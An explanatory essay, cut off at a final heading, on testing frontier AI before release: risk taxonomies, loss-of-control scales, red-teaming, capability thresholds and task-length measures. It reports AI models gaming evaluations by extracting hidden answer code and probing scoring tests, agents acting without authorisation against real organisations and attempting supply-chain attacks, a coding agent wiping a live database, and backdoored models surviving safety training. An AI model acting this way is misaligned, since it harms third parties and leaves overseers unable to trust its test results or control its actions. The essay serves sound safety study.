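# Testing frontier AI for accident risks before release, and why safety frameworks track misuse and autonomy

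## Accidents, misuse and what testing before release involves

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write text and software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long computer tasks with little human help. Before a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind releases a new model, its staff test it for two kinds of danger. One is misuse, where a person might use the model to do harm, such as planning a cyberattack or developing a biological weapon. The other is accidents, where the model might do serious harm that nobody wanted. In the extreme case, people could no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. Testers have found accidents much harder to assess in advance than misuse.

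### Misuse, accident and structure

By 2019, the risks of AI were usually divided into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued for adding a third category. In their account, misuse means that people use AI unethically, and the clearest cases involve malice, such as a forged video meant to disrupt an election or a drone that carries a bomb to a target it recognises by itself. An accident is harm caused by a system behaving in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits someone.

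They added structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use a technology. Their example is the railways of 1914. On one account of the First World War, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive moves into a general war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect if it let one state track another's missile submarines. The other state, fearing for its ability to strike back, would feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

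Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish misuse, accident and structural risks by asking whose behaviour would have to change to prevent the harm. Changing a malicious person's motives or cutting off their access would prevent misuse, and making an engineer more careful or competent would prevent an accident. Changing any one person's behaviour would leave a structural risk roughly unchanged.

In this division, accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes serious harm that neither its developer nor its user intended. Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Structural risk is the risk of harm from incentives and surrounding conditions, with no single culprit or malfunction.

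One event can fall under more than one risk category. In early 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that engineers had switched off the car's emergency brake. Commentators had blamed its vision system, but the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. The engineers feared an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. The crash was an accident, and career and market pressure helped cause it.

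### How later schemes divide the ground

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind have since split accidents into misalignment and mistakes. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they group risks by the remedy each calls for, which leads them to ask who, if anyone, is the adversary. In misuse, the adversary is the user. In misalignment, it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, for example by giving an answer that it knows is wrong but that passes human checking. Mistakes have no adversary. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line and cause a blackout because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. The fourth area is structural risks.

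Whether a harmful act is a mistake or misalignment depends largely on what the model "knows", a word that Shah and colleagues use very broadly. Their usage covers a bias that the model has learned without any deliberation, and even a model whose training has taught it to sincerely believe that a harmful act is good. They therefore do not need a theory of machine minds, but testers cannot directly see what a model knows, so they may not be able to tell whether it deleted a file by mistake or because it was misaligned.

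Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their programme because, they argue, ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well for AI. They concede that such harm looks rare partly because they set a high bar for "severe". They argue by analogy with human error and offer no measured rate of AI mistakes. They also warn that their four risk areas do not cover everything and can overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers.

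The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, sorts the risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include loss of control and reliability failures such as invented facts and flawed code. Systemic risks, such as labour market disruption and damage to people's capacity to think and choose for themselves, come from the wide use of AI across society. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call some of these effects structural. They would also call the race between developers structural, but the report treats it mainly as an obstacle to managing risk, because competition pushes companies to put speed first.

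| What produces the harm | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person means to do harm | Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use |
| The system knowingly acts against its developer's intent | Accident | Misalignment | Malfunction, with loss of control as the extreme |
| The system does harm without knowing it | Accident | Mistake | Malfunction, mostly of reliability |
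| Incentives and surrounding conditions | Structure | Structural risk | Systemic risk, in part |

### Loss of control and its degrees

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It is usually an accident. Bengio and colleagues classify it as a malfunction, and Shah and colleagues treat its active, unintended form as a kind of misalignment.

Loss of control differs from an ordinary malfunction in whether people can still correct the problem. If an agent writes faulty code, the damage may be large, but an engineer who finds the fault can still repair it. Loss of control also differs from a known side effect. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors who had used AI-assisted diagnosis for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. A hospital that learns of this effect and keeps the software has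 made a choice that it can reverse.

Definitions of loss of control differ in how severe a case must be. In their international report, Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for that. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a looser definition, in which people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that, read literally, this wording already covers a model that cheats to raise its score on a test, because its user failed to direct it reliably. The international report's definition excludes that case because the user can easily take back control.

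To settle what people mean by the term, Stix and colleagues went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for an estimate of its economic cost. They placed the 12 on a graph of severity (how many people suffer, and how much) against persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and distinguished three degrees:

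- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and that people can easily contain. Their examples are a coding system that wiped a company's live database after an instruction to change nothing, and OpenAI's web agent Operator, which bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that cause great damage and that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
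- **Strict loss of control** covers permanent harm to humanity as a whole, such as extinction. The other four fall here.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between a deviation and a bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, an inflation-adjusted threshold that the United States government once used to decide which cyberattacks counted as national events. They conclude that deviations are not loss of control. The evidence for that is thin, because they infer the lower limit from what a dozen passages happened to describe. They also used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph effectively has one dimension. The line is still a useful convention, because without it every case of an agent ignoring an instruction would count as a loss of control. They add that small deviations may be early warnings, and that control may be lost too gradually for anyone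 to say when it happened.

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) present a scale designed solely to give early warning of loss of control. They define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or undo the unwanted results. Using a method from military intelligence, they list seven behaviours to watch for: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal that the model learned wrongly in training, and gradual drift from intended behaviour.

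Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' warning levels run from 0, where nobody has observed any of these behaviours, to 5, where control mechanisms have failed and harm is spreading at scale. At level 1 the behaviours appear only in research settings. At level 2 they appear in isolated incidents in real use, or several studies converge on the same behaviour. Level 3 requires consistent patterns across different uses, and level 4 requires widespread incidents with measurable harm. These levels grade the evidence that a bad outcome may be coming, whereas Stix and colleagues' Apollo scale grades how bad an outcome is. An agent that quietly gave itself extra permissions in a customer's system would be only a deviation on the Apollo scale but could still raise the warning to level 2.

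Loss of control over AI can be structural or deliberate as well as accidental. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish losing control *of* AI, where a system gets round its safeguards, from losing control *to* AI, where people gradually hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. The gradual handover is structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, because no single engineer could prevent it by being more careful. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also quote a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which lists an individual deliberately unleashing a powerful system among the causes of loss of control.

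### Three hard cases

Suppose an agent working on an ordinary task breaks into another company's server to get something it needs. This is an accident, even though it resembles a hacker's attack, because neither the user nor the developer wanted it. Shah and colleagues would then distinguish cases by what the agent knew. If it thought the server was part of its assigned workspace, it made a mistake; if it knew its developer would not want the intrusion, it was misaligned. The case is awkward for testers because they measure hacking skill as a misuse danger. A test of that skill can show that the agent is able to break in, but not whether it would do so unasked. That depends on its propensity, meaning what a model tends to do in a given kind of situation.

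An operator might know that nobody has tested an agent for unsupervised work, connect it to a payment system anyway, and find that it sends money to the wrong people. The operator was reckless, but judged by intention this is also an accident, because the operator knew only that there was a risk and did not want the loss. It would not be an accident if the operator had known that the money would go to the wrong people and had accepted that. If the operator used the untested agent because every competitor was doing the same, the accident also has a structural cause, as the Uber crash did.

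The insider case is the hardest of the three to classify. An employee of a developer secretly trains a model to disobey the company. This is misuse in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms because the employee meant harm. But the trained model also knowingly acts against its developer's intent, which is how Shah and colleagues define misalignment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a 2024 test of this technique, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained hidden deceptive behaviour into language models and then put the models through standard safety training. The behaviour survived, and in some cases the training taught the models to hide it better.

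Whether the insider's model would amount to loss of control depends on who can still steer it. If the insider keeps a secret means of command, the company has lost control but the insider has it, so the case does not meet the definition that Bengio and colleagues use, which requires that *nobody* be in control. If the insider can no longer control the model either, the definition may well apply. In that case misuse has led to loss of control, and a developer needs defences against both.

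### The objection to the word "accident"

David Krueger, an AI researcher, wants people to stop dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues that most of the risk of human extinction from AI ("x-risk") is structural, like climate change. He expects companies to release systems recklessly because they do not bear all of the harm themselves. He says that calling the result an accident excuses people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. Calling it misuse suggests that someone wanted the outcome, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, people are just selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large gain to themselves. His main objection is that the two words, used as a pair, leave out this ordinary kind of fault.

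Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper, replied to Krueger's post that the word "accident" does assign blame when people are talking about products. For example, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and hold Boeing responsible for them. To Shah, the word "structural" excuses everyone, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but he still worried that "accident" leads people to think developers only need to take more care, when incentives push them to take less.

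Rob Bensinger, another commenter, expected the suggested replacement of "accident" with "recklessness" to backfire. Researchers who didn't feel reckless would conclude that the danger was low, and attention would shift from the properties of the AI system to the psychology of its makers. He thought the real problem with "accident" was that it sounds minor. He found the underlying distinction natural, since developers either intend the bad outcome or they don't. In mixed cases, he classed the outcome as an accident if the developer's intentions no longer affect what happens, as when a would-be dictator builds an AI system and cannot control it. By the same rule, the case of the insider whose model has escaped control is also an accident.

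Much of this dispute is about what the word "accident" suggests, and on that point Shah and Bensinger have the stronger case. Air crash investigators routinely speak of accidents without excusing anyone. But Krueger's point about incentives still holds, and Steven Byrnes strengthened it in a comment on Krueger's post. He imagined a war in which each side has a powerful AI system that does what its generals ask, and humanity dies in the crossfire. Byrnes would call that neither accident nor misuse, and he agreed that the two words don't cover every case. They work as labels for two kinds of cause, provided that structural causes are listed alongside them.

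It is also practical to keep accidents and misuse apart because the remedies can conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that does what people want will also do it for malicious people. They think that alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. But a developer who treated both dangers as a single category of "harm" could reduce one while increasing the other without noticing.

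### From capability tests to the release decision

Testing before release follows a fairly regular order, which Shah and colleagues set out for misuse. Staff begin with threat modelling, in which they work out who might use the model to do severe harm, what steps they would take, and which abilities those steps require. Then they test the model for those abilities. A capability is what a model can do when it attempts a task or is pushed to attempt it. A capability test is a set of tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, so that staff don't have to carry out a real attack to see whether it works.

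The developer compares the scores with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its own safety framework demands stronger safeguards. A safety framework is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. If the model falls short of every threshold, the developer can argue that the model is safe because it cannot do the harm.

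If the model reaches a threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users ask for, restricting access to vetted customers and guarding the model against theft. A red team, a group whose job is to attack the system, then tries to get past these safeguards. Since a real attacker may put in far more effort than the testers can, Shah and colleagues give the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them. They also want the red team to be independent of the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups do not share blind spots. The red team can be a separate team inside the company or outside testers.

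The results serve as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that although red-teaming can show how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, researchers cannot yet say how much overall risk remains at a given level of difficulty. Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model. The card reports the model's capabilities and safety tests, and some companies now discuss loss of control there.

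Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model, because the rules remain largely voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of these practices into law. They often have to decide without a clear answer about the model's risks. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. The researchers also warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world.

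All of this fits misuse better than accidents. A red team can imitate a criminal to see how far one would get, but an accident may involve no attacker to imitate. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues expect to use broadly similar evaluations and stress tests, and they add a second line of defence that treats the model as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring. Safeguards against outside attackers can wait until outsiders gain access, unless someone steals the model first. Accidents can happen sooner, because the developer's own staff often use a model before customers do, and an agent they run inside the company can do unintended harm.

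## Why a capability can stand in for misuse risk

Developers' tests for dangerous skills rest on a distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, who included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, drew this distinction in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They wanted developers to find out how capable a model is of causing tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or harm on that scale, and, separately, its propensity to do so.

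Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, deception, helping people obtain weapons and a model's ability to copy itself onto outside computers. Tests of propensity, which they call alignment evaluations, check whether a model pursues goals that nobody gave it, resists being shut down, or can be drawn into colluding with other AI systems against people. The researchers expected these to be the hardest tests to build. They left out harm caused by plain incompetence because they thought existing tests of accuracy would mostly cover it.

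They also offered a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. A model without those capabilities cannot do the harm on request or on its own, so at low levels of capability one test covers both dangers. Once the model has them, the developer needs strong controls against misuse and, separately, strong grounds for thinking that the model will behave as intended.

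In misuse, a person supplies the intent, so testers can assume a determined attacker and don't need to predict what the model would do on its own. They still have to test whether the safeguards hold and whether the model provides any uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other means available.

To measure a capability fairly, testers have to bring out everything the model can do, using better prompts, extra tools or further training. This is called elicitation. If testers put in more effort than a real attacker could and the model still fails, the attacker will probably fail too, so the failed test gives a rough upper limit on the danger.

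Safeguards complicate this a little, because refusing a malicious request is itself a propensity, and Shevlane and colleagues include it among the behaviours that alignment evaluations should check. But this propensity is unusually easy to test, because a red team knows exactly what it wants the model to do and can keep trying until the model does it. In December 2025 the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described such measurements by the government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its red team had needed only minutes to find a general way round the safety rules of one generation of models, and several hours for the next, a roughly 40-fold increase. Testers can therefore measure how much effort an attacker needs, although AISI's team could still get past the safeguards of every system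 it tried.

### Both risks as products

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Leaving severity aside, one can write the expected number of harmful events as a product of factors, which differ between misuse and accidents. The figures that follow are invented.

For misuse:

*extra successful attacks = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)*

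Suppose people attempt a certain kind of attack 200 times a year, and 1% of the attempts succeed. If everyone had the model, 3% would succeed. The model would then add 200 × 0.02 = 4 successful attacks a year. Safeguards that denied useful help to half of the attackers would cut the increase to 2.

Testers could measure the rise from 1% to 3% with an experiment in which two groups attempt a harmless version of the task, one with the model and one without. With about 770 people in each group, they would expect around 8 successes without the model and 23 with it, and would have a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. That is a big study, but medical researchers run bigger ones.

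For accidents:

*disasters = uses × failures per use × share of failures that nobody catches*

Suppose customers use a model a billion times, it fails dangerously once in ten million uses, and people or monitoring software miss 1% of the failures. Of the 100 resulting failures, 99 are caught and do no lasting damage, and one becomes a disaster. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in ten million, testers would need about 30 million runs without a failure, since at that rate they would expect three. If they stopped after 3 million clean runs, they could not rule out a rate ten times as high, which would lead to ten disasters.

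Each product has a factor that tests of the model can't measure. For misuse, it is the number of people who will attempt an attack. If that number were 2,000 instead of 200, the same uplift would mean 40 extra successes. Developers have a better idea of how often customers use their models, but estimating the number of attackers is a job for police and intelligence services, and those attackers exist whether or not the developer releases the model. The model changes only the success rate of attacks, which is close to what a capability test measures.

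Koessler and colleagues make a similar argument for capability thresholds. They think risk estimates are still too unreliable to decide a release, while capabilities are easier to evaluate and indicate risk better than training compute does. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk they would accept, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. OpenAI has gone further and made measurability one of its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. This approach suits misuse because a more capable model generally gives an attacker more help. Greater capability can either raise or lower the risk of accidents, since a more capable model may also make fewer mistakes.

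### What a trial with novices could measure

Misuse is not easy to measure, however, as the most careful attempt so far shows. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in a working laboratory to test whether AI models help novices with the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. For eight weeks, 76 of them could use only the internet, while 77 could use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were turned off.

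Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with AI did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, but that gap fell just short of statistical significance. They also generally got further through the work, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold,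 with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62.

So few people in either group finished that the main result is weak evidence about whether AI helps. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rate they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80% chance would have required around 400 people in each group, by the same calculation as for the invented trial above. Few organisations could put 800 novices through eight weeks in a laboratory, and they would have to repeat the trial for later models.

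The upper end of the interval is more useful, since it suggests that AI probably did not raise success on a typical task by more than about 2.6 times. But this limit applies to novices with four hours of training in using mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Participants often failed to get accurate DNA sequences out of the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A skilled user might have got more help from the models. However, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would.

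The trial also gives a reason to distrust cheaper measurements such as written tests. Models had already outperformed experts on written biology tests, and the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology had announced two months earlier that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously couldn't do. Hong and colleagues' results are compatible with some help of that kind, but they don't support the large effect that the written tests might suggest.

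### Simulated networks and the rough ceiling

Hacking is easier to test than laboratory work because the whole attack takes place on computers, and testers can build the target. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks whose computers, services and weaknesses form a chain of obstacles. An AI agent starts with access to the network and tries to carry out the attack by itself.

One such range, The Last Ones, imitates a small and weakly defended company network. To steal data from a protected database, the agent has to explore the network, steal login details and move between machines. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones so that an agent gets credit for partial progress. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimated that the attack would take a person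 about 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, so the agent had to find one itself (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

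These results are much clearer than those from the biology laboratory, but the network was still artificial. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no human defenders were watching, and that an error in the router's settings let the agents reach internal services more easily than intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so we have to infer that from what the agents did alone. The inference is reasonable for an attacker with little skill, who would gain most of what the agent can do, but weaker for an expert, who might gain only speed.

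The ranges also show that elicitation gives only a rough upper limit on what a model can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". A success shows that a model can do at least that much. A ceiling can be inferred only from failures, and a model may fail just because the testers stopped too soon. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models and found that they kept improving as testers let them process more text. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, improved performance by up to 59%. This took no special skill from the operator, and the researchers saw no plateau in the gains.

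A ceiling therefore holds only for a stated budget, and it can go out of date. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and solved an industrial range that the earlier version had failed to complete. Testers can allow for this by giving the model a larger budget than the attackers they worry about could afford, and by repeating the test after each update. With those precautions, the ceiling is still a useful upper limit on what an attacker can get from the model, whatever the attacker's motives.

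### The argument that accidents are harder to assess

The case for thinking accidents harder to assess than misuse has five premises.

1. No amount of elicitation gives a ceiling on propensity. However hard testers push a model, they don't learn what it would do unasked. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of an agent that says it does not object to being shut down. That is poor evidence of how it would act if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown. To predict its behaviour, testers would have to cover the situations it will meet in use, and they cannot list them all.

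2. The failures are rare. A failure rate low enough to escape normal testing can still cause a disaster across a billion uses. Long tasks make the 30 million runs in the example very expensive. At $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy, they would cost about $5 billion.

3. The model may recognise the test. If it does, it may behave better than it would in ordinary use, a possibility that Shevlane and colleagues raised in 2023. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of the human operators was, despite precautions.

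4. The failure arises in the whole system. An agent that misreads an instruction may do nothing worse than waste time if it can only read files, and may destroy a company's records if it can delete them. The outcome also depends on other software and on whether anyone is checking. A test of the model alone leaves all of this out.

5. Harm can come before release. Staff use new models inside the company, and a test can itself go wrong. In August 2026 AISI disclosed an incident from an exercise that ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges. Agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations, which nobody had authorised. AISI later examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target relies on.

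If all five hold, a developer cannot put a limit on accident risk before release in the way that it can, roughly, for misuse.

Most of these difficulties also affect misuse to some degree. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls methods for anticipating misuse immature, partly because a frontier model's capabilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the systems around it. A thief could steal a model before release. A model that recognised a capability test might deliberately underperform. Catastrophic attacks are rare too, but misuse is easier to test for in this respect because testers can stage attacks as often as they like.

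Misuse and accidents differ most clearly on the premise about elicitation. Testers can work out what to look for from an attacker's purpose, and more effort brings them closer to the worst the attacker could achieve. An accident has no such purpose behind it. Testers can search for situations in which the model behaves badly, and finding one proves that a problem exists, but if they find none, they still don't know how many they missed.

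Only some failures are rare. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and in September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Testers can detect and compare behaviour this common with an ordinary number of runs. They need millions of runs only for the failures that remain after the developer has fixed the frequent ones.

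Capability tests can also limit accident risk, but only when the model lacks the skill to do the harm. An agent that cannot break into a well-defended network won't do so by accident either, whatever its propensities. OpenAI could have used the Zero Energy results to support that argument for GPT-5.6 Sol, but not for GPT-6 Astra.

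## Autonomy as a stand-in for loss of control

If a model can't break into a network, testers don't have to predict whether it would try. Developers have applied the same reasoning to loss of control by testing for autonomy, a model's ability to carry out long tasks without human help. To escape human control, a model would have to complete a long series of steps alone, and for years no model could. A low autonomy score was therefore enough to rule out loss of control, whatever the model's propensity to attempt it.

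Testers have mainly worried about two routes to loss of control. In rogue replication, a model copies itself onto computers that its developer doesn't control and finds the money or computing power to keep running there. The other route is the use of AI systems to build their successors inside the developer's own laboratory. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) traces how a developer could lose control this way. A misaligned system doing this work might pass its misalignment on to the next, more capable model.

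Apollo Research assumes three conditions for this second route: the developer uses the system for AI research, the system is highly capable, and it is inclined to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue goals its developer doesn't share. Removing any one would block the route. But developers already use their models for research and plan to do so more, and a scheming model would hide its intentions from testers. Testers therefore had the best chance of ruling out the second condition, high capability.

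### The inability argument

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches how a developer might argue that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm, whatever it tries. This is an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (2024) breaks it into six premises, which look like this for loss of control:

1. A red team has worked out how the model could escape control if nothing restricted it.
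2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for the real steps. A model that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out the escape.
3. The model fails them even after testers have fine-tuned it, meaning that they have trained it further, for example on recordings of people doing the tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out what the model can do.
5. The model will remain unable to do the tasks while it is in use, even if it learns or its developer modifies it.
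6. The red team is about as good at finding ways to escape as the model and its users are.

If all six hold, the model can't cause a loss of control in any realistic use. The argument applies even to a model that would escape if it could, and it doesn't depend on safeguards. It would still hold if the developer published the model for anyone to download and alter.

Testers directly observe only that a model fails the proxy tasks, and choosing those tasks takes judgement. If the tasks are harder than a real escape, a model could fail them and still be dangerous. Testers can guard against this by choosing easier tasks, but then models will start passing while they are still harmless, and the developer will no longer be able to cite failure as evidence of safety. Nobody knows exactly how test scores translate into the ability to escape. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025)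 still listed better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control as work to be done.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, has used this kind of argument. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated that the model could succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes), which was in line with the trend. METR had already concluded that modest further development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to lead to rogue replication or dangerous automation of AI research, so it classed the new model as a low-risk step. Because the earlier conclusion covered models that did not yet exist, it helped with the problem that a model may improve after the test.

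### How testers measure task length

METR's figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of software and reasoning tasks, and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model they then fitted a curve linking the human time to the model's chance of success, which one can write as:

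*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)*

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means finding the values of *h* and *b* that best match the model's recorded successes and failures. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a two-hour task, a one-in-three chance at a four-hour task and an 80% chance at a half-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes.

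The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it does not measure how long the model can keep running. METR chose human time because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step, and because the time experts needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

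The relation is less regular than the formula suggests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

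A 50% horizon is also a lenient standard for ruling out an escape. The model in the invented example would complete an 18-hour task one time in ten, so with ten independent attempts it would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer who relies on the horizon has to leave a wide margin or assume that somebody would notice the failed attempts and intervene.

By June 2026, METR could no longer get a reliable figure for one leading model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run in the same setup (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to get information about the tests METR would use to score it.

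METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but there was so little data on long tasks that the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

The lowest figure is not a safe upper bound on the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, and getting round a test's restrictions is itself a skill that would help in an escape. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based that conclusion on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

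*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and says horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

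The models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers might therefore base their next inability argument on the models' lack of good judgement. That argument would be harder to keep up to date, though, because people have to mark this kind of work and may disagree about it.

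### The parts of self-replication

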